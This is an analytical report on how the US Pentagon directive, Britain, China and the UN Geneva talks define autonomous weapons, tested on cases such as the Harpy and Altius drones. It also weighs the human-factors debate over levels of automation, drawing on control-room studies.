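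Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive does not ban any weapon (Breaking Defense). He added that it does not cover science and technology work, so a laboratory can build an experimental autonomous weapon without senior approval.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision Congress has since enacted on notification of these waivers. The public knows very little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes officials repeatedly declining to name any weapon that had gone through one. Without examples, outsiders can't check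 how officials apply the definitions.

### The definitions tested on hard cases

The crew of a Harpy drone chooses only an area and a class of target (enemy radars), so the drone is autonomous when used this way. But if scouts have found a radar and there is no other within the drone's reach, a crew that launches a Harpy at that radar has selected an individual target, and the drone could then be semi-autonomous.

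Some homing missiles search for their target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected when it switches on. Suppose a pilot fires at a truck moving at 40 km/h and the missile takes 90 seconds to arrive. By then the truck may be a kilometre away, so the seeker has to search a wide area. It will probably find the truck on an empty desert road, but on a busy road it may find a bus instead. The directive sets no minimum probability, so a pilot who takes every precaution on the busy road could arguably meet the definition too. Other rules might forbid the shot, but they would not change the weapon's category.

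A drone such as the Altius, which can attack alone but waits for an operator's approval, seems to fit two categories, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend it to do. The rules for review resolve this by intention, exempting a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one.

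Classifying weapons by intended use is practical because many drones could probably select targets after a modest software change, and senior officials can't review them all. But the intended use can change more easily than the weapon itself. The directive therefore requires acquisition guidance under which officials document, before development and again before fielding, that a weapon is exempt. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify the weapon in ways the exemption doesn't cover. If commanders follow these rules, the Altius won't be used as an autonomous weapon during a battle just because its operators are busy.

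In June 2025 Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio link and could identify and prioritise targets on their own. A drone was semi-autonomous, with or without a link, if an operator chose a particular row of bombers and the drone selected which to hit first. It was autonomous if, after losing its link, it could attack any aircraft that looked like a bomber. Public accounts do not describe the software in enough detail to show which case applies.

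The V2U, a Russian drone in use since February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even when jamming has cut its radio link. If so, it is clearly autonomous, and nobody supervises it while the link is down. But the facts are hard to establish. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

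A similar dispute surrounds the Turkish Kargu-2. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya to attack convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to its operators, and its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously. Examining the wreckage of such a drone may reveal what its software could do, but probably not what its users allowed it to do.

Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The drones are semi-autonomous at launch because the formation is a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

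At 20 km/h, a tank can travel almost 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so each one could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. A tank that a drone has followed the whole time is still one the commander selected. But if the drones have to search again, they can probably recognise a tank's model but not whether it belonged to the original formation. If the area contains the ten tanks from the formation and five others, all equally easy to find, a third of the tanks the drones find will be ones that nobody selected, and some of those may be friendly.

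The directive doesn't specify when a group of targets stops counting as a group. The most natural reading is that the selection lapses once the drones lose track of the tanks, because drones that then searched for that type of tank would be acting as autonomous weapons. The drones would have to break off or ask the operator again. A commander would dislike this rule, since tanks could easily defend against semi-autonomous drones by scattering. Without it, though, one sighting of a formation could justify attacks on any similar tank for miles around. The Pentagon could add a time limit or require continuous tracking, and Just Security urges it to clarify such cases.

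### Britain and China draw the line elsewhere

British military doctrine used to set a much higher threshold. A 2011 doctrine note on uncrewed aircraft described an autonomous system as one that could understand higher-level intent and direction, and so work out for itself how to achieve a commander's aim in the circumstances. A Harpy does not do this, so under this definition it was automated, not autonomous. Britain could therefore promise not to develop autonomous weapons and still build something like a Harpy. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition was out of step with those of other governments.

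Britain has since moved away from that definition. Its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and the government has resisted calls to adopt a new official definition. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, the current British standard is "appropriate human oversight", from guidance issued in November 2024. This standard is close to the American one of appropriate human judgment and about as vague, and it places a duty on people without classifying weapons as autonomous or not.

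China's published definition is narrow. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China listed five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. China's 2022 paper used similar characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called other autonomous weapons acceptable if people can suspend them at any time and the weapons comply with the law of war.

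If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, few armies would want one. A weapon that attacks regardless of the target has little military use, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A weapon with a stop button would also fall outside the definition, even if its operators had no realistic chance of pressing the button in time.

| Weapon | US directive | Britain's 2011 definition | China's five characteristics |
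|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a truck the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside: the crew can stop it |
| Harpy hunting for radars | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside: it attacks only radars and does not learn |
| Hypothetical drone that works out targets from a commander's aims and can be recalled | Autonomous | Autonomous | Outside: people can stop it |

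The American definition is the only one of the three that covers weapons already in service, so it is the most useful for deciding which current projects need a closer look. The British definition applied only to future machines, and the Chinese one only to machines that almost everybody would reject anyway. But a broader definition doesn't make a policy stricter, because the Pentagon can approve an autonomous weapon, while a British or Chinese ban would forbid the few weapons it covered.

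### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, set a deadline of 3 September for the new version of the directive. CSIS notes that the memorandum's yearly reviews put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Horowitz attributed the timing of the 2023 update to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

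There is no clear public sign that the new version has come out. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (a name the Pentagon now also uses), still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August, about three weeks before the deadline. No public report of a replacement seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a version without publishing it. Any changes are therefore unknown, and the 2023 text is still the latest public statement of American policy.

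The memorandum says little about what the new version should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer senior reviews. It also calls for AI that is controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it as needed. A strict version of that requirement would be hard to meet for a drone that searches for targets on its own beyond radio range. The memorandum does not define an autonomous weapon or mention human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could keep the current definitions, loosen the review or tighten it.

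On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, sent six questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked for answers by 26 June. Gallego (2026) wanted to know:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations made by AI
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to cost American forces their access to allied territory
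- how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy would manipulate a weapon into hitting the wrong people
- what safeguards protected civilians in countries that host American forces
- whether allies received briefings about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often
- which staff were responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body for such weapons, had any of its own

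About a week later, NOTUS reported that Gallego had not received a reply, though the deadline had not yet passed. Gallego did not ask about the definitions, but two of the questions went beyond them by covering AI that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's bill that would extend the directive to mission planning. CSIS wants targeting software itself to count as a weapon.

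Congress could also put parts of the policy into law, as a Senate committee has proposed. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. Horowitz told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive worried him less because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like a law that keeps people central to decisions about force.

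### Thresholds and spectrums as triggers for review

A threshold definition sorts weapons by a single test, while a spectrum definition treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Just Security describes autonomy as a spectrum, which is hard to dispute as a description, since a drone that ranks ten possible targets for an officer has more influence over an attack than one that only steers itself.

Even if the Pentagon scored weapons from 0 to 10, it would still need a threshold score to decide which ones to review. Contractors would then argue over scores near that threshold, such as whether a drone should get 5.8 or 6.1. The result would also depend on what the scale measured. The Harpy picks its own targets, but it would rank low on a scale of technical ability and so might not be reviewed.

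Who selects the target is easier to determine and closer to what a reviewer needs to know. However, a definition based on target selection still gives manufacturers a reason to design weapons that fall just short of it. For example, a drone that finds, labels and ranks every target but requires an operator to press a button avoids senior review, however little time the operator has to think.

A spectrum is more useful once a review has begun. Reviewers could give more scrutiny to a drone that searches for targets over a town for six hours than to one that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, although both are autonomous. The directive already makes distinctions of this kind by exempting some supervised weapons that engage only equipment.

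The weakest part of the American threshold is its reliance on intention. The Pentagon could add a short technical check for any semi-autonomous weapon whose software can select a target, even if nobody plans to use that ability. Engineers would have to show what keeps the function switched off, who can switch it on and whether the weapon records the change. This would mean more paperwork for drones like the Altius, but far less than a full senior review. It would also let officials check later whether a weapon had stayed in the category they approved.

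## How arms diplomacy defines an autonomous weapon

Diplomats have spent more than ten years trying to define autonomous weapons. Most of this work has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days to draft elements of an "instrument", which could mean a treaty or something with no legal force.

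The Pentagon's definition determines which weapons senior officials review, while a diplomatic definition would determine which weapons any future bans and duties cover. France supported the group's wording on the understanding that it would set the scope of a future instrument without determining which weapons to ban, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session's opening.

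### Two similar definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation, according to Sari's summary in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

In den Bosch's draft became known as the rolling text because he kept revising it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The group calls this a characterisation because states may still change it. The ICRC supported the current wording as "workable and principled" in its August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

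The characterisation became paragraph 25 of the group's final report. Shortly before the group adopted it, in den Bosch stated for the record that the words "is capable of" govern the whole sentence, according to the United Nations transcript. Under this reading, whether a weapon fits the characterisation depends on what it can do, regardless of its main function or the purpose of its design.

### How each word moves the line

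A drone such as the Altius can attack alone but counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 if its users intend to approve every attack. Under in den Bosch's reading, which depends on capability, it seems to be a lethal autonomous weapon whatever its current setting. Switching it from consent to a 20-second veto would therefore change its American classification but not its Geneva one. This reading closes a loophole but leaves some doubt about how ready a capability has to be. A drone with its autonomous mode switched off in a menu is clearly capable of attacking alone, but one that needs new software may not be.

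The definition in the December text also depends on what counts as human intervention. It still covers a weapon if a person only sets the parameters of its targets. This includes the Harpy and the Phalanx gun in automatic mode, even though the Phalanx's crew can stop it.

A missile that a pilot fires at a particular truck falls outside the definition because the pilot has selected the actual target. Groups of targets are harder to classify. The September wording excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets", close to the directive's "specific target groups". In den Bosch explained that this means a group the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation, not a category of target. He deliberately avoided "group of specific targets" because it would have treated every member as an individual target.

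CNAS (2021) describes a version of the US Army's ATACMS missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles. Each submunition could search for its own armoured vehicle. If officers choose one column of tanks, they have selected a specific group, so the missile is outside the characterisation. Under the wording that in den Bosch avoided, they might have had to pick out each tank first for the missile to be excluded.

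This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on capability. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, can learn the features of a type of target before a strike, and its users decide whether it may attack secondary targets. If the crew chooses one radar and forbids secondary targets, a person has selected the target. The bomb could still select another under a different setting, so a lawyer could probably defend either classification.

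Delegates also argued over whether to join the three verbs with "and" or "or". With "or", the definition would cover a weapon that performs any one of the tasks alone. That would include most homing missiles, which engage without help after launch, unless another clause excluded targets that people had chosen. Sari points out that the rolling text has such a clause, so "or" would change little.

The word "and" has the opposite weakness, because a manufacturer could give a person a token part in one task, such as confirming that an object is a vehicle, and then argue that the weapon no longer identifies targets by itself. Sari would drop "identify" and treat it as part of selecting. The group did this in May 2025 but restored the word in December. He also doubts that a machine ever does either task entirely by itself. The Harpy drone, for example, matches radar signals against a library that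 people compiled, and people also decide how close a match must be.

On 31 August South Africa proposed the wording "positively identify", hoping to make identification more certain. This would probably have weakened the rules, because a drone that could not reliably tell a launcher from a bus would arguably not meet the definition, and the least reliable weapons would then fall outside the rules. Reliability is better treated as a duty, as it was elsewhere in the draft.

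The word "lethal" barely narrows the definition. Under the December text, a weapon counts even if its users employ it only to injure people or destroy objects. But some delegations wanted to add lethality to the characterisation during the final session, which could have excluded a Harpy attacking a radar with nobody nearby.

| Weapon | Geneva wording | "Or" in place of "and" | Intended use in place of capability | Lethal effect required |
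|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen truck | Outside | Inside, unless another clause excludes chosen targets | Outside | Outside |
| Harpy searching for radars | Inside | Inside | Inside | Doubtful if nobody is near the radar |
| Altius set to wait for approval | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Campaigners wanted a standard that a nominal veto could not satisfy. A crew with 15 seconds to stop a missile has some control, but perhaps not enough to be meaningful. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) still used the phrase and argued that nobody can be properly accountable for a weapon without such control.

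The United States has preferred the word "judgment" to "control" since its 2012 directive. An officer can exercise judgment before launch and have no power over the weapon afterwards, whereas control suggests that someone can still direct or stop it. The December text combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows the amount to vary, much as "appropriate" does in the American directive. Delegates were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

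The draft made the phrase more concrete by listing measures that states should take. They should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and reduce automation bias as far as possible.

One measure in the December text asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. An adaptive drone would arguably break this rule if, because its operator was busy, it switched itself from requiring the operator's consent to allowing only a limited time for a veto. It might comply if the operator had authorised the switch before takeoff. Turkey gave a similar reading in September, saying that the clause allows autonomous functions within parameters a person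 has already authorised. France later listed limits on such changes among the matters that still needed discussion.

The order of the words also changed. Britain favoured "control and human judgment" because only people exercise judgment, while states put control measures on their weapons. The African states wanted judgment to come before control and inform it. After the group adopted its report, in den Bosch and the American delegation both spoke of "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" directly modifies only "judgment", which probably made the phrase easier for the United States to accept. Italy added that people may exercise both "directly or indirectly", so the text doesn't seem to require a person to approve each attack.

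Lawyers still disagree about when users must judge whether a strike is lawful. As Sari describes the ICRC's position, users must be satisfied when they activate the weapon that every strike it might make will be lawful. That is realistic only with strict limits on targets, time and area. Sari objects that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object, which nobody knows at activation. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle a sensor later detects is one.

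Sari concludes that when an attack requires judgments the weapon cannot make, it must return the decision to a person, make part of the assessment itself, or break off. He is right that something has to check the object after activation. That doesn't mean software can do this well enough, though the ICRC's limits would at least make its task easier. A Harpy looking for one type of radar along an empty coast has far fewer chances to make a mistake than a drone looking for trucks in a town.

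### March to November 2026

At the session of 2–6 March, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations rejected this as too weak, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a report for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Their objection is reasonable, because an officer can trust a wrong label in good faith. Varella links the American position to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which prohibits the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The dispute may have hardened the position, but the United States preferred "judgment" long before it.

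During that week, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from just over 40 to more than 70. By August, the group included 66 members of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That is just over half of its 128 members, which would be enough to win a majority vote but counts for much less under a consensus rule.

The final session began on 31 August. On 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft that omitted the earlier paragraph on manufacturing and transfers. Under the December version of that paragraph, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He left the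 subject for possible future negotiations.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

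It is fair to say that the prohibitions and duties were diluted. Besides the lost paragraph, the draft had already dropped a rule that autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted the rule back because other objects can stop being lawful targets. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft of the report did not contain.

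The criticism is much weaker when applied to the characterisation, which still covers a weapon that can attack on its own even if its users normally don't let it. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

States then had to decide what to do with the report, and their positions differed widely:

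- *Russia* saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its form, and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.
- *The United States* praised the characterisation and asked for several more years of work, with more meetings and specialist subgroups, on how existing law applies.
- *China* gave a short statement supporting the development of rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone. It did not call for a treaty.
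- *States that want a treaty* saw the text as a basis for negotiations. Brazil had spoken for 39 members, including Germany, Mexico and Pakistan, in favour of banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

China agreed to the report even though the five characteristics in its own definition would exclude nearly every weapon that paragraph 25 covers. The paragraph allows for later changes, so China has not necessarily abandoned its narrower definition.

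The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story published by Chronicle.lu, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The states finally agreed to develop new rules within two years but did not decide whether to make them legally binding.

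One diplomat said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, but that it "remains a possibility" (Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). The deadline is a gain for the states that want one, since earlier mandates only required the experts to formulate elements. Any state can still block the result in 2028.

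Some observers and former officers suggest moving the talks outside the convention, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would remove the veto, but Russia and the United States could stay out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned that parallel talks could deepen the divisions.

### Why the text has a threshold and no numbered scale

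Diplomats do not seem to have seriously considered a numbered scale, perhaps because it would have made agreement harder. A ten-level scale would still have needed a cut-off for prohibitions, as it would for the Pentagon's reviews, and delegates would also have had to agree on what each level meant. They spent two years debating whether to include the word "identify", and each extra boundary would have given 128 states another point to block.

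In den Bosch also wanted a characterisation that would last, unlike the Air Force's scale of technical abilities, which would need frequent revision as drones improved.

A level of automation would also miss much of what concerns the law of war. The Harpy has the same level over an empty coast and over a city, but it is far more dangerous to civilians over the city. The contextual duties address this by limiting where a weapon operates, for how long and how many times it may attack. These limits are matters of degree, but they apply to how people use a weapon that has already met the threshold for the rules to cover it.

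Vague duties also made consensus easier. Russia can accept human control if each state decides what form it takes, whereas Austria fears that many national interpretations will undermine the law. For example, two armies might send the same drone over the same town. One might require an operator to confirm each target while the other only has an officer draw a boundary on a map, and both could claim that their control suited the context.

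Sari would rather leave the concept open than adopt a shallow definition, and expects states to work out the details. That may be acceptable for a working text, but a binding rule would need some minimum requirements to constrain anyone. Critics also object that a threshold set at target selection leaves out human decisions made much earlier. Negotiators could set minimum requirements without ranking weapons, for instance by limiting how long a drone may search a populated area before a person must renew its permission to attack.

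## Whether a single scale misleads designers

The diplomats in Geneva worked without a numbered scale. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, had already urged American weapon programmes to drop levels of autonomy and instead state openly which tasks go to the computer and which to people in each phase. Only some of its reasons apply to every scale; the rest are objections to careless use.

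### The Board's case, tried on an armed drone

Suppose a drone like the Predator takes off, flies to a valley, searches for missile trucks, strikes one after its operator approves, and flies home.

The task force's main complaint was that levels draw designers' attention to the computer, when results depend on how well the computer and the operator work together. For example, engineers might be able to afford either software that lets a drone recognise launchers by itself or a display that shows the operator why the software flagged a truck. Only the recognition software would raise the drone's level of automation, so a manager with orders to reach "level 5" would choose it even if the display would prevent more mistakes. The Predator shows the problems that neglecting the people can cause. According to the task force, sorting the extra data it collected took 30% more analysts, and only 5%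 of the data reached soldiers on foot.

This complaint is fair when applied to the Air Force's chart, which ranks the machine's abilities. It is much less fair when applied to PACT, the British cockpit scheme, because every PACT level specifies what the pilot does. The task force itself accepted that Sheridan's levels began as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer are interacting at a given moment, and it blamed later users for misreading them.

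The task force also objected that levels imply one setting for a whole class of vehicles and a whole mission. No single setting would suit the drone. Takeoff and landing are fairly predictable, and the task force thought that automating them could save 30% of the Predator's operating costs. A strike is less predictable, and nobody can undo it. A designer who picks one level for the whole mission may miss the saving by calling the drone "remotely operated", or automate too much of the strike by calling it "highly automated". That would be a misuse of the scale, though, because Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for one decision at a time, and an engineer can easily rate landing and weapon release separately.

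Rating each phase separately is not enough, however, because several levels can hold at once. In the last minute before the strike, the drone might have these levels on the 2000 version of the ten-level scale:

| Function | Arrangement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Holding course | The software corrects the course, then reports | 7 |
| Pointing the camera | The software will change the view in 10 seconds unless the operator stops it | 6 |
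| Releasing the missile | The software fires if the operator approves | 5 |
| Choosing the target | The software recommends one truck | 4 |

The average level across the missile's functions is 5.5, halfway between needing the operator's consent and giving the operator a limited time to veto, although the missile cannot launch without the operator's approval. The highest level describes only the steering, and the lowest only the choice of target. The task force was right about this problem, which affects any single number for a whole weapon, however carefully an engineer calculates it.

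The task force's last criticism was that the services had turned levels into planning roadmaps, with milestones that listed functions for the computer to perform. It argued that this produced separate functions rather than aircraft that could cope with surprises. Milestones such as "recognises launchers" and "chooses between launchers" would not cover what the drone does when fog rolls in or a bus parks beside the launcher. A better roadmap could include such events, as Clough's chart did in its middle levels.

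The evidence that levels of automation caused the trouble is weak. The task force reported that a single combat air patrol often needed 170 people to support it. But it also reported that planners had expected to run 20 drone reconnaissance patrols, and that demand had grown to 85, around the clock. Growth on that scale would have strained almost any design. The task force did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that did not.

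It also claimed that levels add to fears of uncontrolled machines, and that commanders should understand that people supervise every system to some degree. For weapons, that claim requires a very loose meaning of "supervise", since nobody watched over a CAPTOR mine's attack.

### How automation changes the operator's job

A scale that runs from person to machine suggests that designers can hand part of the work to a machine without changing the rest. Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked this idea in a 2002 paper that compared Fitts-style lists to "abracadabra". They argued that automation transforms what people do, so designers should ask how people and machines can work together, as well as who does what. In 2013 Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues, including Woods, listed the idea that machines can simply replace people in a task among the "deadly myths" about autonomous systems.

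This is partly because someone then has to make sure that the machine does the work properly, according to an abstract in MetaTOC's listing for the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*.

An engineer who reports only that the drone's video search has moved up four levels leaves out how the operator's work has changed. Suppose the operator used to search the video unaided, found six vehicles an hour and studied each for two minutes. New software flags 40 vehicles an hour. If each takes 45 seconds to check, the operator now spends 30 minutes of every hour examining vehicles instead of 12. Instead of searching, the operator has to judge the software's labels and work out what kinds of vehicle it tends to miss. The operator may therefore need different training and shift lengths.

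Supporters of levels knew that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. Parasuraman and colleagues said so when they introduced their four-stage model, and for that reason their procedure has designers check workload, awareness and skill. The objection therefore refutes the view that a level fully describes the operator's remaining job, but it is much weaker against a designer who sets a level provisionally and then tests what job it leaves.

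### The 2018 exchange

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to these disputes, opening with an article by David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms it covered: designers should not use some levels at all, levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they do not address the right design question. The criticism about responsibility clearly applies to weapons. A level 6 rating means the operator had a limited time to veto a strike, but it does not establish who is responsible for the strike if that time runs out.

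Kaber wanted to improve levels of automation by describing in more detail how people respond to each one. He considered the levels handy, and the best thing researchers had to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that a model with poor predictive power is not very handy in safety-critical work. They also thought that keeping the levels until a replacement was found would hinder the search for one.

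Jamieson and Skraaning cited several airlines whose policies had defined cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy of levels. The airlines later revised these policies because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. This reasoning applies well to a drone, whose operator may combine route, camera and weapon modes in the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning also described a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful and nobody said yes, but this reflects only one audience.

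They also listed questions that research on levels had not helped them answer when they planned highly automated nuclear plants, including whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all, and which crew member should do so. The pilot and sensor operator of an armed drone would need answers to the same questions, and the answers could differ between two drones with identical levels of automation.

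Sheridan, who defended levels, conceded that making a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience, art, and trial and error. On that view, levels are at best a rough aid. Wickens (2017), another defender, was more optimistic. He argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that changes to the model of trade-offs built on stages and levels could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

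Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, titled her reply "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design", according to the publication list of her company, SA Technologies. In her slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she presents the level as one choice alongside which function to automate and when. Christopher Miller, who had helped develop the idea of delegating through plays, wrote about what even good schemes lose when they divide a continuous range of arrangements into steps. None of these positions requires assigning a single number to a whole weapon.

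### Four control-room studies

Jamieson and Skraaning had lost faith in levels of automation partly because of experiments in nuclear power simulators. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four of these experiments to look for the lumberjack effect, the trade-off that Onnasch's meta-analysis had found between better routine performance and worse performance after a failure.

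In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of what the process was doing, and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected. But the study did not vary the level of automation, so it cannot show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

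A study from 1998 raised a more basic problem. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often and how long automatic devices ran, and how often people took over from them. Depending on the formula they used, they could get almost any classification. Anyone who tried to calculate an overall level for a drone with dozens of automatic functions would probably have the same problem.

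Two experiments from 2002 did vary the level of automation, using software that helped people carry out written procedures. In one, automation made routine work more efficient (*F*(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014) but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The degrees of freedom are consistent with a sample of only six people. The slides describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

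*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presents the other experiment as a direct test of the trade-off. Eight licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, both by hand and at three higher degrees of automation, and had to cope with a valve that failed to close.

| Measure | Prediction for more automation | Result |
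|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better: *F*(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
| Handling of the failure | Worse | No significant difference |
| Workload | Lower | No significant difference |
| Operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | Worse: *F*(3,63) = 5.12, p < 0.01 |

The evidence for improved awareness is weaker than it looks, because the p value is right at the usual threshold for significance. The slides give an effect size of 0.30, meaning the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the relevant variation, but that figure comes from a separate test for a straight-line trend. The overall result in the table implies about 11% (3 × 2.68 / (3 × 2.68 + 63)).

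Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that in the control-room experiment the valve had failed while the software kept working. Good software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The equivalent for the drone is a targeting aid that works normally while the missile's steering jams, which is very different from an aid that labels a bus a launcher. The experiment is therefore relevant to equipment failures like the jammed steering, but has little to do with errors made by the aid itself.

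They also criticised the measure of awareness, in which operators judged how important various plant readings were rather than reporting what the readings showed. A drone operator may know that nearby civilians matter without knowing that any are present. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could test only part of the trade-off. The operators' own ratings supported the prediction, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.

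The last objection was that eight crews may be too few. If more automation worsened crews' handling of failures by half a standard deviation, comparing eight crews under two conditions would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Their critics have the stronger argument about this experiment, which is too small and too indirect to show that the trade-off is absent. But the critics lack good evidence that the trade-off is present among experts. In the meta-analysis's four experiments without students, the correlations between degree of automation and routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1. Designers of an armed drone should test trained crews rather than rely on such figures to predict how they will perform.

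### Faults of the scale and faults of its users

| Criticism | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Different functions have different levels at the same moment | Any single number for a whole weapon |
| Operators combine functions in ways that have no natural order | Any single number for a whole weapon |
| Automation creates new work for the operator | Any scale used alone to describe the operator's job |
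| Levels predict expert performance poorly | Any scale used for forecasts, but not for description |
| Levels draw attention to the computer | Mainly scales that rank the machine's ability |
| Designers fix one level for a whole mission | Misuse |
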